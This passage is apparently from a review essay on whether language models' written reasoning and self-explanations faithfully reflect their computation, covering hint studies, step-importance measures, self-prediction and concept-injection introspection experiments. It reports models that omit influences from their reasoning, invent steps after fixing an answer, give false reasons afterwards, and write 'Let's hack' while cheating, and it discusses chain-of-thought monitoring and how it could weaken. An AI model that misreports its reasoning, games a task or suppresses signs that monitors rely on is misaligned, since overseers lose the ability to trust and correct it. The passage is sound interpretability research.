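The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.45, so most of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning. The main experiment used three small models and the professor hint. In it, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and task, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. When the answer was in the metadata, the direct effect was usually larger.

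The indirect effect shows that the reasoning helped to cause the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the individual steps contributed. Some chains of thought state their answer, and one that closes with "so the answer is B" will make B more likely even if everything before it is padding.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question 128 times, to see whether a hint missing from one chain would turn up in another. If *n* of the answers follow the hint and *c* of those acknowledge it, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen chains does so is:

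1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With the professor hint, one model scored close to 90% for 16 chains, while the other two stayed below 50%. Hints in the metadata or in a visual pattern hardly ever came up, however many chains the researchers included.

The 90% score is possible even if few chains acknowledge the hint. If all 128 answers followed the hint and 16 chains acknowledged it, the score would be 12.5% for one chain and about 90% for sixteen. The result shows that the model can mention the professor, but someone who reads a single chain would usually not learn of him. Chen and colleagues found that chains that left the hint out were longer than those that acknowledged it, so lack of space is not a convincing explanation for the omission.

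Some accounts are false. Barez and colleagues discuss one of Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs, in which the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Without mentioning the hint, the model wrote that a cosine came to 0.8 and that this led to 4. Internally, it had worked backwards from 4 and invented a cosine value that would fit.

If a hint changes a model's answer but the model's account doesn't mention it, the account is incomplete. To show that the account is false, researchers need evidence about the steps it does contain. This difference matters less to someone checking for bias, because an account can omit the influence they are looking for even if every step in it is real.

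### What written reasoning is good for

Barez and colleagues hold that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. By their standard, a chain of thought is faithful if its steps affect the answer, the answer depends on them, and no critical cause is missing. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but concede that a chain of thought can faithfully report unsound reasoning.

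Barez and colleagues doubt that models can regularly meet this standard, because a network does many things in parallel while a text can follow only one line of thought. A model might recall that √144 is 12 while also calculating it. Models also correct mistakes without saying so. One might write that a triangle's third side is 16 cm and then use 13 cm in the next step. Barez and colleagues regard such a text as partly useful, since the answer is right even though the stated steps don't lead to it.

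They mainly criticize researchers who treat chains of thought as explanations. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and 217 relied on a model's written reasoning as an account of what it had computed. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers did.

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agree that chains of thought are incomplete but want to use them for monitoring, where a second program reads the reasoning and flags signs of trouble. Models that cheat on a task have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and a monitor can catch this without a full account of the computation. Korbak and colleagues argue that such signs appear because models need to write down their reasoning on hard tasks and tend to do so on easier ones. A model could lose this tendency or learn to suppress it.

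The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest, since Barez and colleagues also recommend that developers keep using chains of thought for monitoring. They still disagree about how often a dangerous action requires more reasoning than a model can do without writing it down. The hint studies provide little evidence on this, because a model needs hardly any reasoning to choose an answer that the prompt gives away. They test only the tendency to write reasons down, which Korbak and colleagues never considered robust.

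The argument that some tasks require written reasoning may also be getting weaker. Korbak and colleagues expected fewer tasks to require it as models improved. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), recent frontier models can already do enough without it to cast doubt on the future of chain-of-thought monitoring.

### Which steps change the answer?

Several studies in 2026 measured the effect of individual steps. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off chains of thought after each sentence, as Lanham and colleagues had done, and recorded how confident the model was in its answer each time. They tested three open reasoning models on maths, logic and science problems, and kept only cases where the reasoning had helped.

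The models' confidence in an answer usually jumped at a single sentence, and the answer then stayed the same. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. After it, the models often expressed doubt and rechecked the result, but this had almost no effect on the answer. The researchers also changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the jump, and in 95% when they came after.

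Some of the text after the jump may be genuine checking rather than performance. If a check had found a mistake, the answer would have changed and the jump would usually have come later. So the checks after the jump are mostly ones that found nothing wrong, which can happen with genuine checks too. But a reader who takes the expressions of doubt literally will think the model is less certain than it is.

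Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether a reader can tell which steps matter. They had small Qwen3 models solve maths problems. From each point in a solution, they let the model finish 50 more times and counted how often it reached the same answer as before. The importance of a step is the change it makes:

importance = P(same answer | text including the step) − P(same answer | text before the step)

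In one solution, the model wrote two very similar sentences questioning whether it had made an error. The first had no effect. The second led it to find a wrong sign in the position of a point, and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Only about 2% of steps in the main test changed the probability by clearly more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick these steps out from the text, and also trained some specially for the task. They scored the results on a scale where guessing gets about 0.02. Because the measurements of importance are themselves uncertain, even a perfect reader could not reach 1:

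| Final answer | Specially trained readers | Roughly the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.28 to 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Right | 0.065 to 0.10 | 0.51 to 0.64 |

Untrained readers did far worse. Wrong answers may be easier partly because the decisive step is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot. All the readers were language models, so the study does not show how well mathematicians would do.

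Du and colleagues also applied their measure to a hint test. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal disputes in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong, and had it reason before giving a verdict. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that mattered. With a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, this fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. In most cases, the hint seems to have settled the verdict before the reasoning began.

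A step that scores zero can still be necessary, though. If a model would calculate the same intermediate result every time, writing it down changes no probabilities, even if the model could not finish without it. Deleting the step is not a reliable test either. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing a single step rarely matters, probably because chains of thought are repetitive and the model can recover the information from another sentence.

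*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) reduced this problem by using a task with little redundancy. The researchers gave models lists of facts about made-up names and asked questions that required two to six lookups. In an invented example, the keeper of Zarn is Grunkum, Grunkum lives in Velt, and Dorsal lives in Pim. Asked where the keeper of Zarn lives, the model writes "Grunkum" and then answers "Velt". The researchers also ran a second version in which the keeper is Dorsal, and replaced the activations for "Grunkum" in the first run with those for "Dorsal" from the second. If the model uses its written step, its answer should change to "Pim".

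With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed to the predicted name in 76.9% of cases. Putting the activations in a random place lowered the figure to 11.3%, while replacing the fact in the prompt instead raised it to 83%, which is about the most the method could achieve. On this task, the answer therefore depended mostly on the written steps. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less as the questions got longer, with the figure falling from 68% for two lookups to 30% for six.

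Editing the written name changed Qwen3-4B's answer 88.2% of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that tests based on editing text overstate faithfulness. But they replaced activations at only one layer at a time, and the activations for later words may already have contained information about the original name from earlier layers. The true figure could therefore lie between the results from editing text and those from replacing activations.

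Finding similar features inside the network is weaker evidence of faithfulness than any of these interventions. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning. The overlap was fairly high but hardly predicted how much the answer depended on the shared features. Some features that did affect the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

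### The same model, asked afterwards

None of these tests compares a chain of thought with a later explanation of the same answer. Young's study allows a rough comparison, because reasoning models write their reasoning first and then a separate answer for the user. When a hint had changed the answer, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained words referring to the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. Such words don't prove that the model acknowledged the hint's influence, and the prompts hadn't asked for an explanation in the answer.

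In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to list, for example, the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Einstein was almost always among them. They then inserted a sentence about avoiding Einstein at the start of the model's reasoning, written as if it were the model's own. The reason given was hatred of humans in the extreme version, and pseudoscientific groups' misuse of his name in the mild one. Afterwards, they asked the models why Einstein was missing. They did this for 50 different lists, with 100 answers from each model for each version.

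| Model | Reason inserted | Lists that still had the item | Explanations that gave the inserted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mild | 44% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8% | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B | Mild | 7% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 8% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mild | 14% | 14% |

The inserted sentence usually changed the list, so the models' answers depended on their reasoning. Yet when asked to explain themselves afterwards, the models mostly gave other reasons, such as a wish to cover a range of scientific fields. The last column may somewhat understate DeepSeek-R1's admission rate, because the researchers seem to have asked the question even when the item was still on the list. If every admission came from a list without the item, the rate would be about 63% for the mild reason but still only 7% for the extreme one.

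The models reported the mild reason far more often than the extreme one, which suggests that they did not simply lack access to the extreme reason. Training that discourages hostile statements would produce this pattern, much as social pressure led Labov's New Yorkers to misreport how they pronounced their r's.

Here the chain of thought was clearly the better source, since it contained the sentence about Einstein. But the researchers had put that sentence there themselves. If a cause never appears in the reasoning, like the run of B answers in Turpin's prompts, the chain of thought will not reveal it either.

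## Does a model explain itself better than an outside observer could?

A model that names the real cause of its answer may only have guessed it. Some of the people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies were right about what had influenced them, but observers who hadn't taken part, and so couldn't introspect, were right just as often. Likewise, a language model's self-explanation is evidence of privileged access only if it is more accurate than the explanation another model could give from the same evidence.

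The result therefore depends on what evidence the other model gets. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, say that a model has strict privileged access to a fact if it can reliably recover the fact because its internal states encode it, while an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot. For a fair comparison, the observer should also know whatever the model could have learned about itself in training. For example, GPT-4o can say that OpenAI made it, but any other model trained on the same announcements can also say who made GPT-4o.

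### Self-trained and cross-trained predictors

Suppose researchers want to know whether model A has privileged access to how it completes a text. They record its answers to thousands of prompts and turn each answer into a question about one property, such as its second letter. (If they asked for the whole answer, A could ignore the question and complete the prompt as usual.) They fine-tune A on these questions and the correct replies, which makes it a self-trained predictor. They also fine-tune a different model, B, on exactly the same material about A, which makes it a cross-trained predictor. Both then make predictions about new prompts, without writing out any reasoning. Here is an invented example:

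| New prompt | A's real answer | Second letter | A predicts | B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the summits of Mount | Fuji | u | u | v |
| Lion, zebra, giraffe | elephant | l | l | l |
| France, Japan, Portugal | China | h | h | p |
| Cat, dog, horse | rabbit | a | o | a |

A gets three right and B gets two. B's mistakes are the second letters of *Everest* and *Spain*, which it might have written itself.

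A could also have won because it is better at spelling, so the researchers repeat the test with B as the target. If A is the better predictor overall, it will also predict B better than B does. If each model is best at predicting itself, general ability can't be the reason. Both models should also beat always guessing the most common letter.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran this test on the leading models of the time. They trained each predictor on 30,000 examples from six kinds of task and tested it on six others.

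| Target | Accuracy of the target itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4 also predicted itself best, while GPT-3.5's advantage was less than one percentage point. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Two further results are harder to explain by what the models had learned from the examples. The first concerns probabilities. If a model answers *cat* 60% of the time, *bear* 30% and *bat* 10%, it should give *a* as the second letter of its answer with a probability of 70%. The training examples gave only the most likely answer, not the probabilities. Yet on a task about animals, self-training cut Llama's average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while a cross-trained model's error was 21.3.

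For the second result, Binder and colleagues changed the self-trained GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This fine-tuning included no new questions about itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, with some layers working out *Fuji* and later layers picking out the *u*. This would explain why the models could not predict features of long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. The reason may be that a single forward pass cannot produce a whole review.

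A model that simulates itself can predict what it will say without knowing why, much as a speaker can by trying a phrase out silently, so its success at prediction isn't evidence that it can explain itself. The advantage disappeared when the question came closer to explanation. When asked whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer, the self-trained Llama was right 74.5% of the time and the cross-trained GPT-4o 76.5%.

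### Is similarity enough?

A sceptic can accept all these figures and still deny that the models have special knowledge of themselves. If both models predict A's answers by simulating their own, B will do well only where the two agree, and A will do better because no model resembles A more than A does. Testing the pair in both directions doesn't remove this advantage, since each model still resembles itself most.

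One reply is that A's advantage is still privileged, because B cannot run A's parameters. But a closely related model could then do almost as well as A, and its success would hardly count as self-knowledge. Some evidence suggests this happens. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that models explained a Llama model's features better the more similar they were to it, and that its immediate predecessor did about as well as the model itself. The near-twin comparison on grammar also found no advantage for the model itself.

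The self-prediction result still has value despite the similarity objection. A developer who wants to know what a model would do in an unusual situation may not care whether the forecast comes from self-knowledge or from resemblance. But before researchers can call an advantage privileged access, they need to compare the target with closely related models as well as unrelated ones.

### Can a model tell its own temperature?

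Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. The system raises each token's probability to the power 1/temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, while a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, used this setting to argue for a modest notion of introspection. On their definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause it. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it had done so. Gemini claimed, among other things, to have read the poem aloud several times, which Comșa and Shanahan judged to be an imitation of how human writers talk.

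Comșa and Shanahan then asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered that the temperature was low. At a high temperature, it wrote of "relentless hordes" and "love hidden in quivering scents", and answered that the temperature was high. They counted this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature had affected the sentence's style, which had led to the report. They were clarifying a concept and did not try to measure how often such reports are right.

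Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping patient's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she says she has a fever, her report is accurate and her fever helped to cause it, but anyone in the room could have read the same thermometer. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less.

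To see what the reports depended on, Song and colleagues asked four newer models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always called their temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. In a second experiment, the models judged their own sentences and those of other models. They did no better on their own sentences than on the others, and no better than chance on either.

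The first half of this dispute is about how to use a word. The experiments are more damaging, because they found that the reports were right no more often than guesses would have been. A correct report may therefore have been luck, and a lucky report fails even the modest definition, because the temperature did not help cause it. The choice of models may explain some of the failure. Comșa and Shanahan had picked an older Gemini model because its writing changed more with temperature, which would make the setting easier to guess from the text.

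A model has one clue that a reader lacks, which is the probability it gave each word. If it kept producing low-probability words, it could infer a high temperature even from a dull sentence about elephants. The models in the experiment showed no sign of using this clue.

### What would have changed the decision?

A patient whom a model rates "high risk" might ask what would have to be different for the rating to be "low risk". The answer is a counterfactual explanation, which researchers can easily check by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation.

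Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models this way on income, house prices and heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, such as age and education, so the researchers could collect the model's decision on every possible combination. They therefore knew exactly where each decision changed. They scored a suggested change on two qualities. It was valid if it really altered the decision, and minimal if no smaller change would have done so:

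excess distance = distance to the suggested case − distance to the nearest case that alters the decision

An invented patient has a blood pressure of 135, on a scale that spans 100 points. The model would classify the patient as low risk at 118 or below, so the smallest valid change has a distance of 0.17. If the model suggests 90, the suggestion is valid, but its distance is 0.45, an excess of 0.28. If it suggests 128, the suggestion is invalid, because a patient who acted on it would still count as high risk.

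When the researchers simply asked for a change, the models mostly suggested larger ones than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave valid suggestions every time but overshot by an average of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would make it value a house above $1.5 million, it gave the largest house in the data, with every feature at its maximum, in 46% of cases, which doesn't show how small a change would be enough.

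When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often made changes too small to work. On the income task, the share of valid suggestions fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the models found the smallest working change only about 15% of the time.

Unstable decisions don't explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for one model, and 91.4% of its invalid suggestions stayed invalid under every wording. Prompting the models to consider how they would respond to each possible change hardly helped. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) likewise found that models often make decisions that are inconsistent with the counterfactuals they gave.

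The experiments show that the models' self-knowledge was poor, but neither result shows whether an outside observer would have done better. Another model might have placed the boundary just as badly, or worse. It remains unclear whether the models knew anything about themselves that an outside observer couldn't have learned.

### Explanations that help an observer predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), a group with some of the same researchers, got a more favourable result from a less demanding test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer to predict another, without requiring the model to locate its boundary. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* had used a similar idea earlier. In one of its examples, a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, so a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too.

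The 2026 test covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven collections, on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas:

1. A model decides a case and explains its decision.
2. The researchers choose a similar case, usually a real record that differs in one or two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first decision, and predicts the decision on the second case.
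4. The predictor tries again with the explanation.

Predictors were already right most of the time without the explanation, so the researchers measured how much of the remaining room for improvement it filled:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. This is a normalised gain of about 35% (0.0955 / 0.275), the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points.

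The researchers then replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude's cited her low pay, junior position, age and education. The five predictors then had to predict GPT-5.2's decision about a similar employee who had more education and had been at the company longer. All five were right when given GPT-5.2's own explanation and wrong when given Claude's.

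On average, though, normalised gain was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with a model's own explanations than with other models', depending on the model family. The advantage held even when the other models were stronger. But for the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with others', so other models' explanations provided nearly nine-tenths of the benefit.

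Mayne and colleagues found that some explanations led all five predictors to get the second case wrong, and called these highly misleading. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for most of the others. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

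The percentages may overstate how often an explanation caused a wrong prediction, because the predictors might have been wrong about some of these cases without it. The gain also varied widely by subject, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all the Gemma models made predictions worse.

### The August 2026 experiments

The decisions in these studies were simple choices between two answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used an automated investigator to look for odd behaviour in replies to real users' requests. In one request, a program contained a function called *randomNum(max, min)*. Gemma 3 27B said that *randomNum(10, 2)* returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. To test whether the names *max* and *min* had caused the mistake, the investigator changed them to *a* and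 *b*. The number of replies with the mistake fell from 26 of 30 to one.

Thousands of such experiments produced claims of the form "this edit would change that behaviour". The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were plausible too, because the investigator had thought them worth testing.

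The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge these claims. They trained one version of each model on claims about itself and another on claims about the other model, using 23,944 examples for each version. On new claims about either model, the other model did as well as the model itself when both had been trained on claims about that model. All four versions matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that had no such training and saw only the conversation.

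Training made the models better at judging claims about themselves and at recognising the influence of hints that the training had not covered. Without the cross-trained models for comparison, one could easily mistake this improvement for introspection.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave an outside predictor three tools for reading a model's activations, including a verbaliser, which turns activations into prose. None improved its judgements. The verbaliser often described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but it stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. A model's activations could therefore contain plenty of information but nothing that amounts to a reason. Alternatively, they may contain the relation between cause and behaviour in a form that current tools miss.

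### Do the designs explain the conflict?

The studies gave the outside models different evidence and asked different questions:

| Study | Question | What the outside model had | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | What is one property of the answer? | The same training | 13 and 17 points of accuracy |
| Binder and colleagues | Would a hint or challenge change the answer? | The same training | None |
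| Song and colleagues | Is the temperature high or low? | The same prompt and sentence | None |
| Mayne and colleagues, 2026 | Why this decision? | The case and the decision | 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Would this edit change the behaviour? | The same training | None |

In the 2026 study of explanations, the outsider saw only one of the target's decisions. Had it seen thousands, it might have learned that time at the company affects GPT-5.2's decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge in a summary that the models may simply have learned facts about themselves during training. The models also sometimes wrote the explanation before the decision, so the explanation could have influenced the decision, as a chain of thought does. The study therefore shows that a model's own explanations are slightly better than those of a poorly informed outsider.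 This is compatible with the August experiments, which found no difference when the outsider was well informed.

The large advantage in the 2024 experiments probably has a different source, self-simulation. A model can produce a one-word answer internally and report its second letter. But to judge whether an edit to the prompt would change a long reply, it would have to simulate many replies to both versions. Self-simulation should fail on such a question, and the 2024 models had no advantage on the most similar question they were asked, the one about hints.

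One result doesn't fit this account. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Li and colleagues did find a self-advantage on hints, using the same two models as the August study. Karvonen and colleagues guess that the effect may be fragile, or that a model may have to learn its general habits before training can bring out any privileged knowledge, which would take more examples when the behaviour is varied. Nobody has yet tested the second guess with a much larger set of examples. There is fair evidence that some models can predict their own short answers unusually well, but little evidence that they know the reasons for their behaviour better than a well-informed outsider does.

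### Useful without being faithful

Mayne and colleagues measure an explanation's faithfulness by how much it improves an observer's predictions, but an explanation can improve predictions while naming the wrong cause. If a model relies on an employee's salary but cites her junior rank, an observer who believes the explanation will still predict correctly whenever rank and salary rise together. Tests that change one or two features in real records will include some cases like this, and others that expose the mistake because only the rank changes.

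Explanations can also help by correcting the predictor's own biases. Without an explanation, the model gpt-oss-20b predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the decision had stayed the same. With one, this fell to 18%. Any sensible text might produce some of that improvement, which would help explain why other models' explanations did so well.

An explanation can be more useful than another that is closer to the model's computation. For the Qwen 3 models, short explanations written for the user helped predictors more than the models' chains of thought did. The chains were more than five times as long, so the important factors may have been harder to find in them.

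How much an explanation helps also depends on the reader. In the 2026 study, explanations raised the accuracy of weaker predictors by 11 or 12 percentage points and that of stronger ones by about 5. Karvonen and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. The explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. They improved the predictions of weak models, which could predict little on their own, but worsened those of strong models.

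## Can a model report a change made inside it?

Some critics argue that language models cannot explain their own answers because of how they produce text. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, points out that a model asked for an explanation just runs again and predicts more tokens. A real account of how the first answer arose would have to draw on the parameters, activations or training data behind it. If the model cannot access these while writing the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt makes no difference. Sarkar calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

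Sarkar's example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and that legal databases contained it. He would like chatbots to say that they cannot explain their own behaviour, and then to offer arguments for and against their answer.

A model's explanation of its behaviour is more predicted text, but it may still depend on the process that produced the behaviour. A witness's testimony is also more speech, yet it can depend on what she saw. A model can't look up its training data or inspect its parameters, but it does reuse stored activations from earlier tokens. Researchers can test whether its reports draw on these activations by changing them while keeping the text the same.

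### Planting a concept

Lindsey did this in 2025 with concept injection, which adds the activation pattern for a known concept to a running model. To get the pattern for *bread*, he recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for the same request with other words:

concept vector = activations for *bread* − average activations for other words
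new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

Here is an invented example with three activations instead of thousands:

| | Activations |
|---|---|
| "Tell me about bread" | 2, 5, 1 |
| Average for other words | 2, 1, 2 |
| Concept vector for *bread* | 0, 4, −1 |
| Activations during the experiment | 3, 1, 4 |
| The same with *bread* injected at strength 2 | 3, 9, 2 |

The prompt told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to say it detected something before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text. The yes-or-no question also matters because, if Lindsey had only asked what the model was thinking about, the model could have started with "I am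 thinking about" and then written "bread" because the injection made that word likely.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 control trials without one, so its false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. It did best with abstract nouns such as *justice* and *betrayal*. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, and even on successful trials the model may have invented some of what it wrote. When he injected a pattern for text in capital letters, the model fairly described it as connected with loudness or shouting, but the experiment could not confirm its remark that the thought seemed "overly intense".

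To check whether the injections just made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns before unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. The model might also have said yes because that was the easiest way to mention *bread*. In another version of the prompt, the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention *bread* without saying yes. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

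The explanation in the prompt seems to help a lot. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but the model seemed to have noticed the injected concept in only two of the 50 replies.

### Reading back stored activations

Lindsey kept the injection going while the model answered, so the model could have been reacting to an ongoing disturbance. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ruled this out. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, while it processed a fixed opening exchange. Then they switched the injection off and asked the model whether there had been one. The words were the same with and without the injection, so only the stored activations could affect the answer.

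When they asked without further explanation, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then gave the model a document about how it might access its earlier activations, which included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. This is good evidence against the general form of Sarkar's argument, since the answer depended on an earlier change inside the model that had not changed the text.

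Even when the model was almost certain to answer no, the researchers found signs of a "yes" in its intermediate layers. They used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations directly into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They had injected concepts into layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64. The probability of "yes" started to rise around layer 48, peaked around layer 60 and fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Someone who read only the model's answers would have concluded that it had not detected the injected concepts.

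Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model uses stored activations to judge what it had meant to say. He showed Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as *bread*. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. When he injected *bread* into the activations from before the forced reply, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say the word, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting *bread* after the forced reply had no similar effect. The result resembles the choice-blindness experiments with swapped photographs, except that Lindsey also planted a trace of the intention to say the word.

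### Saying yes for the wrong reason

An injection may make a model more uncertain in general, and an uncertain model may say yes to things it would normally deny. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that answers to plain factual questions hardly changed after an injection. But answers to questions the model often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, changed by up to 25.8 percentage points. With several prompts, these answers changed more than the answers about the injection did. A critic's replication, *Introspection or entropy?*, compares the introspective question with unrelated ones in a similar way and concludes that current open models do not meet the conditions for introspection.

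The results also depend on the prompt in ways nobody predicted. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 combinations of wording and background document. They scored each by averaging how often the model said yes after an injection and how often it said no without one, so guessing would score 50%. Qwen's scores ranged from 50% to 84%. The highest came from a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient, paired with a page of meaningless filler text. For a precise question about injections, the document about stored activations raised Qwen's score from 50% to 70% but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 75% to 38%, worse than guessing.

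Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used stricter controls on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected 821 concepts at many layers and strengths. At the best layer, Qwen reported detecting an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%, and neither reported one in a few dozen trials without an injection. But at many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection, which it had no way to detect. At one of the better settings, it also said in 29% of replies that the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

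At the better layers, these false claims were still less common than claims to detect a real injection, so Lederman and Mahowald think the models do detect something there. At the other layers, answering yes is poor evidence that a model has noticed anything about itself.

### Noticing something without knowing what

A model can detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, neither Qwen nor Llama named the right concept in more than 14% of coherent replies at any layer. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word, so it seems to have defaulted to the word it was already most likely to produce. The models' wrong guesses were also unrelated to the injected concept, whereas partial recognition should have produced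 related ones.

Even the correct names may not show that the models recognised anything. An injection of *bread* makes a model more likely to write about bread, so a model that has noticed an anomaly and starts to describe it may reach the right word simply because the injection is still pushing it there. Three further results support this explanation:

- When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its reply, correct naming fell dramatically.
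- Correct names appeared later in the replies than wrong ones, as they would if the injection needed time to affect the text.
- When the model's previous turn was "Bread." instead of "Ok.", detection improved by at most 11.4 percentage points in Qwen, but naming improved by up to 17.7.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which people detect that something has happened but invent a story about what it was.

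Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had a more favourable result. Their model chose the injected concept from a list of nine after the injection had stopped. With the best prompt, it was right 99.9% of the time for *programming* and 89% for *death*, but never for *cats* or *bread*. Choosing from a list is easier than answering an open question, though. A stored trace of programming could make the model more likely to choose that option, as an earlier conversation about programming might, even if the model had not recognised the trace as an injection.

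### Altered, or just unusual?

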